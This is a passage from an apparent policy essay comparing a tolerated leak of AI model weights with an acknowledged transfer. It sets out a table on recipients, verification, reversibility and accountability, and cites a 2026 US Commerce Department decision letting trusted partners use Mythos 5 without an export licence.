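In an acknowledged transfer, the owner can give chosen users a model's abilities while keeping the weights on its own computers. For example, Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that in late June 2026 the Commerce Department allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without an export licence. These partners were major US companies and government agencies, so the case is not a precedent for sharing with China.

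| | Tolerated leak | Acknowledged transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Whoever finds the gap, and anyone they pass the copy to | Chosen by the owner, though the recipient may still pass it on |
| Conditions | None | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Verification | The owner cannot inspect how the recipient uses it, and the recipient cannot ask whether it is genuine | Inspections and tests, if the terms include them |
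| Reversibility | The owner can close the gap but cannot get weights back | The owner can end access to a model it hosts but cannot get weights back |
| Accountability | Nobody admits to the decision | Named people have to defend it |

Copied weights cannot be recovered, even if they were shared openly. A government could send the weights openly if it were sure it would never want the model back, and it could still choose the recipient and the terms. If it were less sure, it would do better to keep the weights and sell or lend access, although it would then have to watch for distillation.
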